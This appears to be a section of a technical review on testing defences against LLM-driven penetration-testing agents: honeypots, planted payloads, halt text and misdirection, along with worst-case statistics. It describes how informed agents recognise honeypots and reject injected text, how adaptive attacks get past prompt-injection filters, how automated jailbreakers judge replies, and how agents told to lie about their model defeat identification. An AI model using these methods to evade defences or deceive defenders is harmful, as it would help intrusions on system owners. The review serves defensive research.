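More knowledge doesn't always help the attacker. *Rouxii* describes an earlier study of 130 professional security testers, in which those who knew that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. A defender might therefore benefit from announcing that decoys exist without revealing what they look like. Tests that include only unaware and fully informed attackers would miss this effect.

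### CHeaT's informed attackers

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested eight informed versions of PentestGPT, all running on GPT-4o. They prepared 2,000 inputs, half clean and half containing payloads, to train filters, fine-tune the model and supply examples. For the test, GPT-4o reworded each input.

| Attacker | Payloads rejected | Harmless inputs rejected | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
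| Unaware | – | – | 83.92% |
| Excerpts from the CHeaT paper added to each input | 6.47% | 8.83% | 78.14% |
| Similar payloads added to each input | 10.59% | 8.08% | 74.02% |
| Simple text filter | 16.67% | 5.75% | 70.39% |
| Filter built on a language model | 94.61% | 66.08% | 5.00% |
| Techniques described in its instructions | 98.67% | 94.12% | 1.04% |
| Optimised warning before each input | 99.65% | 99.02% | 0.35% |
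| Fine-tuned model | 81.76% | 49.17% | 10.69% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 82.46% | 25.07% | 14.19% |

Extra information changed how often GPT-4o suspected a trap, but not how well it recognised one. With excerpts from the paper added to each input, it rejected harmless inputs slightly more often than payloads. When the description of the techniques went into its standing instructions instead, it rejected almost everything. Its accuracy was close to chance in both cases (49% and 52%).

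Training improved recognition, and the majority vote judged 79% of inputs correctly. But the test was easy for trained attackers, because every test payload reworded one in the training set. These attackers would probably recognise fewer payloads that a defender had written from scratch.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that none of these attackers meaningfully weakened the defence and report a similar trend on other models, but their results for those models are less reassuring. When attackers were given excerpts from the paper, the defence succeeded 48.73% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.34% against Llama 3.1, and these attackers rejected only 7.67% and 1.62% of harmless inputs. The paper gives no figures for attackers unaware of the defence on these models in the same test, so the size of the drop is unknown. In the earlier single-response test, the ten best techniques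 in the ten best data points had succeeded 80% of the time against Claude and 71% against Llama. If those rates are a fair guide, giving attackers the excerpts cut the defence's success by about 20 to 30 percentage points, while the attackers rejected few harmless inputs.

### The cost of suspicion

The stronger measures cut the defence success rate to between 0.35% and 14.19%, but they also rejected 25% to 99% of harmless inputs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that such an agent is too suspicious to work because it avoids most legitimate attack paths. They also say that even 14.19% is too high for an attacker that meets many traps. Their estimate treats the traps as independent.

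They measured suspicion on single inputs, though, and did not run any of these attackers through a whole attack. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an attack needs four pieces of genuine information, and rejecting any one of them ends it. The defended network also contains two payloads on the agent's path, and a payload that works ends the attack too. If all these events are independent, and the unaware attacker never rejects genuine information, the rates in the table give these chances of success:

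| Attacker | No payloads | Two payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 100% | 2.6% |
| Majority vote | 32% | 23% |
| Techniques described in its instructions | 0.001% | 0.001% |

For the majority vote, for example, the chance with two payloads is 0.7493^4 × 0.8581^2 = 23%. Because it is suspicious, this attacker loses two thirds of its successes on an undefended network, but on the defended one it succeeds about nine times as often as the unaware attacker. The reply is therefore convincing for an agent that rejects 94% of what it reads, but not for one that rejects 25%.

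The calculation is rough, and its assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A real network may offer several routes, and an agent could return to information it had set aside, which would make false alarms less damaging. But real networks contain far more harmless data than payloads. If one input in 20 holds a payload, only about 15% of the majority vote's alarms would be correct, so an operator could not simply trust them.

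Running whole attacks would settle the question. The tester runs the unaware and the informed attacker on both the undefended and the defended target, which fills in the four cells of the calculation with real results. The informed attacker needs its own undefended runs because they show how much its caution hinders it. Varying how readily a filter raises an alarm would also be useful, because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report one setting for each filter, but an attacker could choose a more tolerant one.

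### An attacker that knows the signs of honeypots

In September 2026, *Rouxii* reported nearly the opposite result, that information made the attacker more suspicious and more accurate. Its agent uses a fixed set of tools to examine the services on a machine, and an LLM chooses which tools to run and decides whether each service is real. Two versions of the agent differed only in their prompts. The informed version received a rule for classifying honeypots, and the harness pointed out any known signs of a honeypot in each tool's output.

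The test used three open models of about 30 billion parameters each, from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, to examine eleven network set-ups in twelve rounds. With comparison runs of PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, this produced 1,544 reports. The unaware version identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%), and the informed version identified 979 (97%). The unaware version mistook the one real service in the test for a honeypot in seven of 142 verdicts (4.9%), and the informed version did so in one of 142 (0.7%).

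The 97% combines two kinds of service, and the evidence for them is not equally strong:

| Service | Unaware | Informed | Real service for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login (SSH) | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) | Yes |
| Industrial control, including its web page | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) | None |

Every industrial service in the test was a honeypot. An agent that labelled all of them as honeypots would have scored 100%, so the rise from 11% to 97% doesn't show that the informed version could tell a honeypot from a real industrial controller. *Rouxii* therefore reports no false-alarm rate for these services. The remote-login result is stronger evidence, because identification rose while false alarms fell. But the 0.7% false-alarm rate comes from 142 verdicts on the same real service, so it isn't an estimate for real servers in general.

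The informed version was told which signs to look for and how to interpret them, which is closer to giving it the answer than to warning it. *Rouxii* understates this help when it attributes the improvement to framing, on the grounds that the same signs appeared in the tool output of both versions.

The study used paired questions, only one of which included a warning about honeypots, to isolate the effect of the warning alone. The warning led the unaware version to avoid 183 of the 795 targets it had chosen to attack (23%), and the informed version to avoid 234 of 584 (40%). These targets included real services, so the attacker may have avoided some that would have let it in.

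### Why the two results differ

The two defences give an attacker different things to recognise. The honeypots in *Rouxii* were three well-known open-source programs. Every copy of such a program tends to make the same mistakes when imitating a real service, and researchers have catalogued those mistakes for years. CHeaT plants new text among a machine's real data. That text may contain no sign of deception, because a false version number looks just like a true one, so a list of earlier examples would help an attacker little.

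The attackers' information also matched the test more closely in *Rouxii* than in CHeaT. The informed agent in *Rouxii* had signs for recognising the same programs it later faced, whereas most of CHeaT's informed attackers had to generalise from examples, though only to reworded versions of them. An agent can also question a service several times and compare the answers, while CHeaT's attackers judged each input separately.

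The models also differed. In CHeaT's results, Claude and Llama made better use of the paper than GPT-4o did, and newer models might do better still against planted text. No study has tested CHeaT's payloads and standard honeypots against the same informed models, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the defences.

Researchers could improve these tests by giving the agent the signs of two honeypot programs and testing it on a third. This would show whether it has learned to recognise deception or only those two programs. They could also test the agent on a honeypot whose owner has changed the published signs. Until someone runs these tests, defenders should assume that an informed attacker will recognise an unmodified standard honeypot.

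### Attackers with a limited budget

An attacker can undermine a claim that a defence delays attackers or raises their costs just by spending less on the machines it suspects. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, another study from September 2026, tested this with 12 vulnerable machines and eight honeypots. The attacker ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had between $1 and $5 for model fees.

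The attacker first screened out the most suspicious machines, which removed four of the eight honeypots and no real machine. It then ranked the rest by how genuine they looked, how serious their weakness was and how much money it had already spent on them. After breaking into a machine, it checked again whether the machine was real and left if it wasn't. The comparison attackers chose machines at random or divided the budget equally.

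With $1, all three policies averaged 0.33 confirmed break-ins to real machines. With $5, the full policy averaged 3.66, compared with 3.00 for equal division and 2.33 for random choice. Each average comes from three runs, so the $5 averages represent totals of 11, 9 and 7 break-ins. This agent could break into only four of the 12 machines, so the full policy was close to the maximum.

Avoiding decoys explains little of that advantage. At $5, the full policy spent $0.18 on honeypots and equal division spent $0.23, but the first confirmed break-in cost each of them about $0.90. Saving five cents would not pay for another machine. The study also removed one part of the policy at a time:

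| Policy with $5 | Real machines confirmed | Spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| No screening before the attack | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| No check after breaking in | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| No penalty for money already spent | 0.33 | $0.00 |

The penalty for money already spent mattered most. Without it, the attacker spent nothing on honeypots, but only because it got stuck on other machines and made little progress. Money spent on honeypots is therefore misleading unless the tester also reports the break-ins.

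Checking for a honeypot after breaking in cut the attacker's average cost of entering one from $0.50 to $0.04. The check was right about all 16 machines in its own test, but it relied on a permission that the test network gave to real machines and denied to honeypots. Many companies also deny that permission to their real servers, which the check might then mistake for honeypots. The 92% saving is therefore best read as the result for an attacker with a nearly perfect detector. Defenders who claim to impose costs still have reason for caution, because a cost measured on an unaware attacker could largely disappear once the attacker can recognise a honeypot and leave.

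### How well the attacker can check its success

Detectors like that one help because an attacker often cannot tell real success from false success. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (June 2026), Soosahabi and Namsani worked out how much a defence can gain from this in jailbreaks where an automated attacker sends many prompts to an AI system and a second model judges which replies are harmful. If the defence refuses every prompt it detects, the judge easily recognises the refusals and the attacker keeps trying. As long as the defence misses some prompts, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as attempts increase.

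Misdirection replaces the refusal with a reply that looks cooperative but is useless. The judge accepts some of these replies, so the attacker ends up with a pile of apparent successes, many of them false. Let d be the share of harmful replies that the defence misses, m the share of real successes that the judge rejects, and f the share of misleading replies that it accepts. In the worst case for the defender, where every prompt would work if the defence missed it,

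share of apparent successes that are real = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + f(1 − d)]

Suppose the defence misses 5% of attacks and gives misleading replies to the rest. Soosahabi and Namsani estimated that a lenient panel of judge models accepts 71% of misleading replies as successes (f) and rejects 3% of real successes (m), so only 6.7% of the apparent successes would be real. A strict panel accepted 8% of misleading replies and rejected 18% of real successes, which raises the share to 35%.

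If an attacker checks K of the apparent successes by hand, the probability of finding at least one real one is at most 1 − (1 − share)^K. With five checks, that limit is 29% for the lenient panel and 88% for the strict one. The protection from misdirection depends heavily on how well the attacker can check its results, and it disappears if checking is easy and reliable. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude that case from their model.

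They also tested an informed attacker on 50 tasks. Its judge allowed for replies that were cooperative but useless, and accepted a success only if the prompt worked in two out of three repeats. Against misdirection, the unaware attacker had no real successes and the informed one had two (4%). Against plain refusals, both had five (10%). The informed attacker's three fewer successes against misdirection could easily be chance. Each run also stopped at the first apparent success, which was false in 35 of the informed attacker's 37 cases. An attacker who discovered the mistake could use the remaining attempts, so 4% may understate the threat.

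Network attacks fall on both sides of this boundary. An agent can find out in seconds whether a planted password opens an account, but it is harder to tell whether the account belongs to the real system. ARTEX often reported planted secrets as genuine. A test of misdirection should therefore state what the attacker can check. For example, if the operator can independently check a stolen record, the test should let the attacker check it the same way.

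### Learning from repeated encounters

CHeaT's informed attackers and the agent in *Rouxii* received their knowledge before the test and could not revise their approach after a failure. Research on protecting honest agents shows how much the ability to revise can matter. Researchers usually use a fixed set of hostile texts to test defences against injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ten such defences by letting an LLM rewrite the text over a few rounds, given only each version's success rate.

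When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed test set made four defences look more robust than they were. Five of the defences had kept the success rate of the fixed texts close to zero, but adapted texts got past all of them except Progent, which restricts what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise hostile text. The most extreme case was a filter called PIGuard, which stopped every fixed text, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded against it.

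Testing a defence against one adaptive attack is not enough. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke 13 defences for image-recognition systems, even though the developers had already tested them against adaptive attackers. Likewise, the eight informed attackers in CHeaT should not be taken as the best that an attacker could do.

For defences against attack agents the roles are swapped, so the payloads stay fixed while the attacker's instructions change. A test could run as follows:

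1. Let the attacker make a set number of attempts on defended practice machines, and revise its instructions after each one.
2. Freeze the agent, then run it on new machines with new payloads of the same kind.
3. Give a second copy of the agent the same amount of practice on undefended machines, and test it on the same new machines.

The second copy is needed because practice also makes an agent better at attacking in general. If the first copy breaches 40% of the new defended machines and the second breaches 25%, only the 15-point difference comes from experience of the defence.

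During practice, the attacker in *AutoDojo* always found out when a text had worked, but an attack agent that has stolen from a decoy may record a success and learn the wrong lesson. Telling the agent after each attempt whether it reached the real target would give it more help than most real attackers get. The tester can run the practice once with that information and once with only what the agent could observe, to find out how much the defence depends on the attacker not knowing that it has failed.

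## Choosing attacker models and reporting the worst case

A defender can't choose which agent attacks, so a result for one pairing is weak evidence about the next attacker. The tester needs a panel, which is a set of pairings that represents the attackers a defender may meet, and a rule for combining their results. Changing either the panel or the rule can change the overall result by tens of percentage points.

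### Choosing the panel

The panel should include current closed models, because frameworks such as ARTEX can run on them. These models are hard to test because many refuse attack tasks. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues chose their 15 models partly from the most popular ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and partly from those found in real incidents, such as DeepSeek's. Refusals made most of the strongest closed models unsuitable. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which the researchers could use as members of a cyber programme. A model that refuses the tester may still work for a criminal with a jailbreak, so testers should report which models they could not run.

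Open-weight models belong in the panel because an attacker can run them without a provider that might refuse the task or close the account. An attacker can also remove their safety training, so the panel needs one altered this way too. This table shows why both kinds matter. It gives the conditional halt rate for each payload in KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues' benchmark of text that halts malicious web agents. The uncensored model had its own configuration, and the other four ran in the default agent.

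| Payload | GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.3 | Qwen3.6 | Uncensored Qwen3.5 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 82.8% | 74.4% | 47.8% | 39.5% | 22.4% |
| Imitation system message | 96.6% | 89.4% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 20.4% |
| Legal notice | 73.5% | 27.9% | 14.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Optimised string | 11.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The uncensored model was the hardest to halt with the legal notice, but Gemma4, an ordinary open-weight model, was harder to halt with either of the two strongest payloads. A tester who assumed the uncensored model was the worst case would have overestimated how well both of those payloads work. The effect of the missing safety training also can't be measured from the table, because the uncensored model is a version of Qwen3.5 and the ordinary Qwen model is Qwen3.6. Testing an altered model alongside its unaltered original would isolate that effect.

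The panel also needs several harnesses. *AgentTrap* tested five of them on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against a honeypot designed to make the agent hand over its API key. Three of the harnesses reached the real target in all nine of their runs, while the other two never reached it in six runs. The harness mattered much less in CHeaT's single-response tests, where the five best techniques in the five best data points succeeded 79% of the time against AutoAttacker, 83% against PentestGPT and 84% against PenHeal. A harness probably matters most when the trap depends on something the harness controls, such as access to a key.

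Finally, at least one pairing should have instructions that warn the model about the defence, since these sharply reduced halt rates in KILLBENCH. Testing every pairing of six models and four harnesses, with 40 runs each with and without the defence, would take 1,920 whole attacks. Single-response tests take little compute, so they can cover the full panel. The tester can then run whole attacks with the pairings that were hardest to affect, the strongest attackers, and the pairings that real intruders use most.

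### Two meanings of "worst case"

Suppose a defender has two traps and tests them on two models. The figures are defence success rates.

| | Trap 1 | Trap 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Model B | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Lowest value for each trap | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The tester can calculate the worst case in two ways. The first is to average each model's results over the traps and take the lowest average, which is 55%. This describes an attacker who picks one model and keeps it. The second is to take the lowest result for each trap and average those, which gives 20%. This describes an attacker who always uses the better model for each trap.

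The second figure can't exceed the first, and the two are equal if one model is the most resistant to every trap. With the default agent in KILLBENCH, Gemma4 had the lowest rate of the four ordinary models on all four payloads, so both figures are 11.6%. Adding the uncensored model lowers the second figure to 10.7% and doesn't change the first.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use the second definition. Next to the results for their four models, they show a worst-case panel with the lowest of the four rates for each combination of technique and data point. They regard this panel as a conservative lower bound because an attack agent can't know in advance which model suits the next input. For example, an attacker who chose GPT-4o for its resistance to hidden characters would be vulnerable to false version numbers.

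This objection holds for a single run that meets many traps. If both traps in the example lie on the attacker's path, act independently and end the attack when they work, models A and B each get through in 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of runs. An attacker who could switch to the better model before each trap would get through in 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. The second definition would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from an attacker who can't switch.

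The objection is weaker when the attacker can try again. Suppose instead that each trap guards a separate machine, and the attacker sends both models to each machine in separate runs. The trap has to stop both, which happens in 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of cases if the runs are independent. That is slightly below the 20% worst case, although the attacker never had to guess which model was better. The suitable definition therefore depends on the number of traps in one run and the number of runs the attacker can make. If a test reports only "worst-case success" without stating the order of averaging, the figure could be either 55% or 20%.

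### The most resistant model changes with the traps

In CHeaT's single-response tests, GPT-4o was the least susceptible of the four models over all combinations, with a defence success rate of 55.34%. But over the ten best techniques in the ten best data points, GPT-4o was the most susceptible, at 86.37%, and Llama 3.1 70B was the least, at 71.43%.

Some of this reversal comes from the combinations left off the shortlist. The full test had 187 combinations and the shortlist has 100, which leaves 87. If every combination counts equally, the average for GPT-4o on those 87 was

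(187 × 55.34 − 100 × 86.37) ÷ 87 = 19.7%

The same calculation gives about 52% for Llama. GPT-4o was therefore very resistant to the payloads that a defender using the shortlist would never deploy, which lowered its overall average. The true figures will differ somewhat because the techniques had different numbers of payloads.

In the whole-machine test, where CHeaT stopped every attack, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used payloads from the shortlist and ran PentestGPT only on GPT-4o, the model on which the shortlisted payloads worked best. They may have chosen GPT-4o for its skill at attacking, since they describe GPT-4 systems as widely regarded as the strongest for offensive tasks. However, the test can't show whether CHeaT would also have stopped PentestGPT running on Llama.

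When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues estimate the effect of several traps in a row, they call Llama the strongest of their models and calculate that at least one of five techniques picked at random from their "trap" group would work more than 95% of the time. Llama was the strongest on the shortlist, but GPT-4o was harder to affect over all combinations, so which model counts as strongest depends on where the five techniques come from.

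The models' order of susceptibility also changes with what the attacker knows. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added excerpts from their paper to each input, GPT-4o was the most susceptible model, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro the least, at 36%. With a majority vote of several detectors, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, at 14%, and Llama the most, at 30%.

In KILLBENCH, which model is more resistant depends on the task. Over all malicious tasks, the imitation system message halted 20% of exposed Gemma4 runs and 45% of exposed Qwen3.6 runs in the default agent. On the cybercrime tasks, it halted 52% of the Gemma4 runs and 38% of the Qwen3.6 runs. There were only 50 of these tasks, all versions of five requests, so the reversal may not hold on other cybercrime tasks. The reversal is still a reason to choose the most resistant model using results from tasks similar to the attack the defender fears.

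For a claim about prevention, the worst pairing is the one with the highest breach rate on the defended system. The model that best resists traps may not be in that pairing, because an attacker also has to be able to break in. Suppose model C breaches 80% of undefended targets and the defence stops three quarters of those attacks, while model D breaches 20% and the defence stops one quarter. Model D is harder to stop, but it breaches 15% of defended targets, compared with 20% for model C.

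### Averages that hide the pairings

*AgentTrap*, published in October 2026, has the widest panel of any whole-attack study discussed here, with 16 pairings and three runs of each. With its full defence, the share of attacks that reached the real target fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. The results by pairing are much less even:

| Pairing | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | With the defence | Runs in which the defence captured the API key |
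|---|---|---|---|
| CAI on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| pentestagent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CAI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| PentestGPT on Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Strix on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| PentestGPT on Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Each of the other ten | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 in nine, 1 of 3 in one |

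The first two pairings accounted for five of the eight prevented attacks. In 11 pairings the defence prevented no attacks, so the worst case in this test is no protection. The only key captured in those 11 pairings came from pentestagent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which still reached the real target in all three runs.

Chance could have produced nearly as many as the ten pairings in which every attack succeeded despite the defence, so they are not strong evidence that it fails against most attackers. If the true attack success rate were 79.2% for every pairing, each would have a 50% chance (0.792³) of succeeding in all three runs. On average, about eight of the 16 would do so, and there would be ten or more about one time in five. The pairings that failed in all three runs are better evidence of real differences, because the chance of two or more such failures would be less than 1% if every pairing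 had the same rate. The captured keys are further evidence, because all nine came from the same two harnesses. The test therefore shows that the defence affects some pairings far more than others, but three runs are too few to identify every pairing that resists it. According to the paper, substantially more runs are planned for each pairing.

KILLBENCH has the opposite strength, with 550 runs for every payload and pairing. Its average halt rates over payloads and configurations range from 8.9% for Gemma4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2, a roughly fivefold spread. Taking the minimum for each payload from the published results lowers the figures much further:

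| Payload | Mean of 13 pairings | Lowest of the four models in the default agent | Lowest of all 13 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Imitation system message | 46.3% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AutoGuard and the imitation system message each had the lowest of their 13 values against Gemma4 with instructions to ignore stop signals. The other two defences had theirs against the uncensored model. AutoGuard and the imitation message each halted one pairing about 98% of the time and another about 1% or less, so a mean of 47% doesn't describe either attacker.

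### Why the lowest measured result is too low

Suppose a defence succeeds 80% of the time against each of five models, and the tester runs ten trials with each. By chance, the defence will score below 80% against some of them, so if the tester reports the lowest score as the worst case, it will average about 65%. This is the same selection bias that affects a shortlist of payloads, but in the other direction, because the tester picks the lowest score.

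The error falls with more trials per model and rises with more models. With 100 trials for each of the five models, the expected minimum is about 75%. With 20 models and ten trials each, it is about 55%. A study that tests more models can therefore report a lower minimum than another study, even if the defence and the models' true rates are the same.

The minimum is almost meaningless when each pairing is run only a few times. If a defence's true prevention rate were 50% against every pairing, a test with 16 pairings and three runs of each would have an 88% chance of measuring a rate of zero for at least one pairing. The error is much smaller in KILLBENCH, because each rate comes from hundreds of runs and the gaps between models are large.

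The simplest remedy is to rerun the two or three lowest pairings and report the new results. In the example with five models, the lowest would probably return to about 80%. Rerunning only the lowest risks missing the pairing that is truly the worst, which may have scored higher by chance the first time.

### Simultaneous confidence bounds

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for a statement about several models at once, because each 95% interval may miss the true rate 5% of the time. With five independent models, the chance that at least one interval misses can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. Simultaneous intervals keep the total chance of any miss at 5% or less. The easiest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of models. With five models, each interval may miss 1% of the time, so the tester calculates a 99% interval for every model.

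Suppose the lowest of the five results is six successes in ten trials. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%, and the simultaneous one from 19% to 92%. With 100 trials per model and a lowest result of 75 successes, the simultaneous interval would be 62% to 85%. The interval for the worst case itself runs from the lowest of the five lower limits to the lowest of the five upper limits. Usually both limits belong to the model with the lowest result.

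A defender who only needs a floor can get a slightly higher one if the tester calculates a one-sided 95% lower limit for each model, without correction, and reports the lowest. This is valid because the floor can be too high only if the limit for the truly worst model is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. For 75 successes in 100, the floor is 67%. The correction is still necessary for statements about each model separately or for an upper limit on the worst case.

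For the 16 pairings in *AgentTrap*, the simultaneous interval for the attack success rate is 12% to 100% after three successes in three runs, and 0% to 88% after none in three. These intervals overlap from 12% to 88%, so the results don't show that any particular resistant pairing differs from any particular susceptible one, although the panel as a whole contains evidence that the pairings differ.

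### Models that are not in the panel

No interval accounts for a model that the tester left out. If Lee and colleagues had not included Gemma4, the lowest halt rate for AutoGuard without special instructions would have been 39.5% instead of 22.4%. An untested model could therefore have a lower halt rate than the reported minimum, while noise biases that minimum downward. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

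A simple calculation gives a sense of the risk. Imagine that the tester draws n models at random from the same pool as the attackers and measures each one perfectly. The chance that the next attacker's model is more resistant than all the tested ones is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or 17% for five models. With 95% confidence, the share of attackers whose models are more resistant than the whole panel is at most

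1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a panel of attacker models is a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the defence would score below its panel minimum against at most 45% of all models for a panel of five, and at most 18% for a panel of 15. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 models. Real attackers are more of a problem than this calculation suggests, because they choose models deliberately and new ones keep arriving. A panel's minimum is therefore the worst case only for that panel on that date.

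### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can start again after a failure has a better chance than the rate for one run suggests. If each run has a 5% chance of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

After 14 runs, the attacker's chance of at least one breach is above 50%. To keep that chance below 5% over 20 runs, the defence would need a breach rate of about 0.26% per run. Showing this would take roughly 1,440 independent runs without a breach, using the same upper limit as in the whole-attack tests. Few testers could do that many, so a claim about persistent attackers usually needs a limit on the number of attempts as well as a low breach rate.

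An attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts also depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the 5% comes from a defence that always fails against one pairing in 20 and never fails against the others. An attacker who picks one pairing at random and repeats it 20 times still has only a 5% chance, but one who tries all 20 pairings once is certain to get in. Switching models between attempts can therefore work better than repeating the best one. The tester can measure the difference by repeating some attacks with the same pairing on the same target and giving other attackers a sequence of different pairings.

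Detection can reduce the benefit of trying again. If every failed run has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, and an alarm ends the campaign, the chance that the attacker ever gets in is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 9.5%

For this reason, a trap that prevents few attacks by itself may still be valuable. The benefit disappears if the attacker can return from a new address and the defender doesn't connect the two attempts.

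### Worst case or usage-weighted average

A usage-weighted average gives each model a weight equal to its share of real attacks. Suppose 70% of attackers use a model against which the defence succeeds 90% of the time, 25% use one with a rate of 60%, and 5% use one with a rate of 5%. The weighted average is

0.70 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.05 × 5% = 78%

while the lowest rate is 5%. The average answers how many of next month's attacks the defence would stop if attackers didn't change their behaviour, which is useful to an organisation that faces a steady stream of opportunistic attacks. An attacker who wants one particular target can test several models and use the third. The average also becomes out of date once attackers learn about the defence. If 30% of all attackers moved from the first model to the third, it would fall from 78% to 53%.

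Setting the weights requires data on what attackers use. OpenRouter's ranking covers all kinds of customers, so it is a poor substitute. The decoy services that Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built could provide better data, since they correctly identified the model and the harness in about nine runs out of ten. The model classifier was about as accurate on a harness or a kind of task that was not in its training data. When an agent gave its model's name, the services could also recognise models that no one had catalogued, so a tester would know what to add to the panel.

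Counting the names that agents give would produce bad weights, because only 49% of the names in these tests were correct, while 25% were placeholders and 18% belonged to retired models. Of the 15 models, 13 gave the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues therefore discarded the known false names and took the first valid name in each run. That name was correct in 89% of runs.

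Attackers can defeat that rule by telling the agent to lie about which model it is. In a test with six models, such an instruction cut the accuracy of declared names from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell equally far because it accepts any name that looks valid. The accuracy of identification from writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%. Style is therefore the safer source of weights when attackers hide their model, but it identified the model correctly only about half the time in the main tests, which used all 15 models and varied tasks.

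Even with better identification, the data will omit attackers who avoid decoys, because a decoy records only those who visit it. These attackers may also avoid the defence under test, in which case the weighted average would be too high. For a valuable target, the worst case over the panel is therefore the better main figure. The weighted average can appear beside it as an estimate of everyday performance, with the source and date of its weights.

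### The results table

Readers need the result for every pairing so that they can calculate either worst case or apply their own weights. Disruption to legitimate agents should also be measured on several models. Lee and colleagues measured it only on GPT-5.2, the model that their payloads halted most often on average. They divided the fall in completed harmless tasks by the halt rate, and AutoGuard had the lowest ratio, at 1.13 percentage points of lost harmless tasks for each point of halting. Combining the harmless losses on GPT-5.2 with the halt rate for Gemma4 would mix results from two different agents.

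The tester should record exact versions, because a provider can change a model without changing its public name. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues give the version of each general-purpose harness they used, such as OpenClaw 2026.10.3. For an open-weight model, the tester should also record any alteration or compression.

The table below shows invented results for a set of decoys. Each pairing of model and harness attacked 40 different machines, once with the decoys and once without. Defence success is the share of defended runs without a breach, and the intervals are simultaneous for all five pairings. The last column shows how much the decoys reduced the share of harmless tasks that an honest agent with the same model and harness completed, in percentage points.

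| Model and harness, with versions | Test date | Breaches without decoys | Breaches with decoys | Defence success (95% interval) | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A 5.1, harness X 2.0 | 9 Nov 2026 | 34 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 97.5% (83–100%) | 2 points |
| Closed model A 5.1, harness Y 1.4 | 10 Nov 2026 | 33 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 90.0% (72–98%) | 3 points |
| Open model B 3.6, harness X 2.0 | 11 Nov 2026 | 30 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 95.0% (79–100%) | 6 points |
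| Open model B 3.6, harness Y 1.4 | 12 Nov 2026 | 31 of 40 | 9 of 40 | **77.5% (57–92%)**, minimum | 5 points |
| Model B 3.6 without safety training, harness Y 1.4 | 13 Nov 2026 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% (88–100%) | Not tested |

The last pairing has the highest defence success, but it breached only five machines without the decoys, so it is too weak an attacker to support a claim about prevention. Leaving it out lowers the average from 92% to 90%. The pairing with the lowest defence success is the one to run again on new machines. Until then, the defender should plan for a breach rate that could be as high as 43% in a single attempt.
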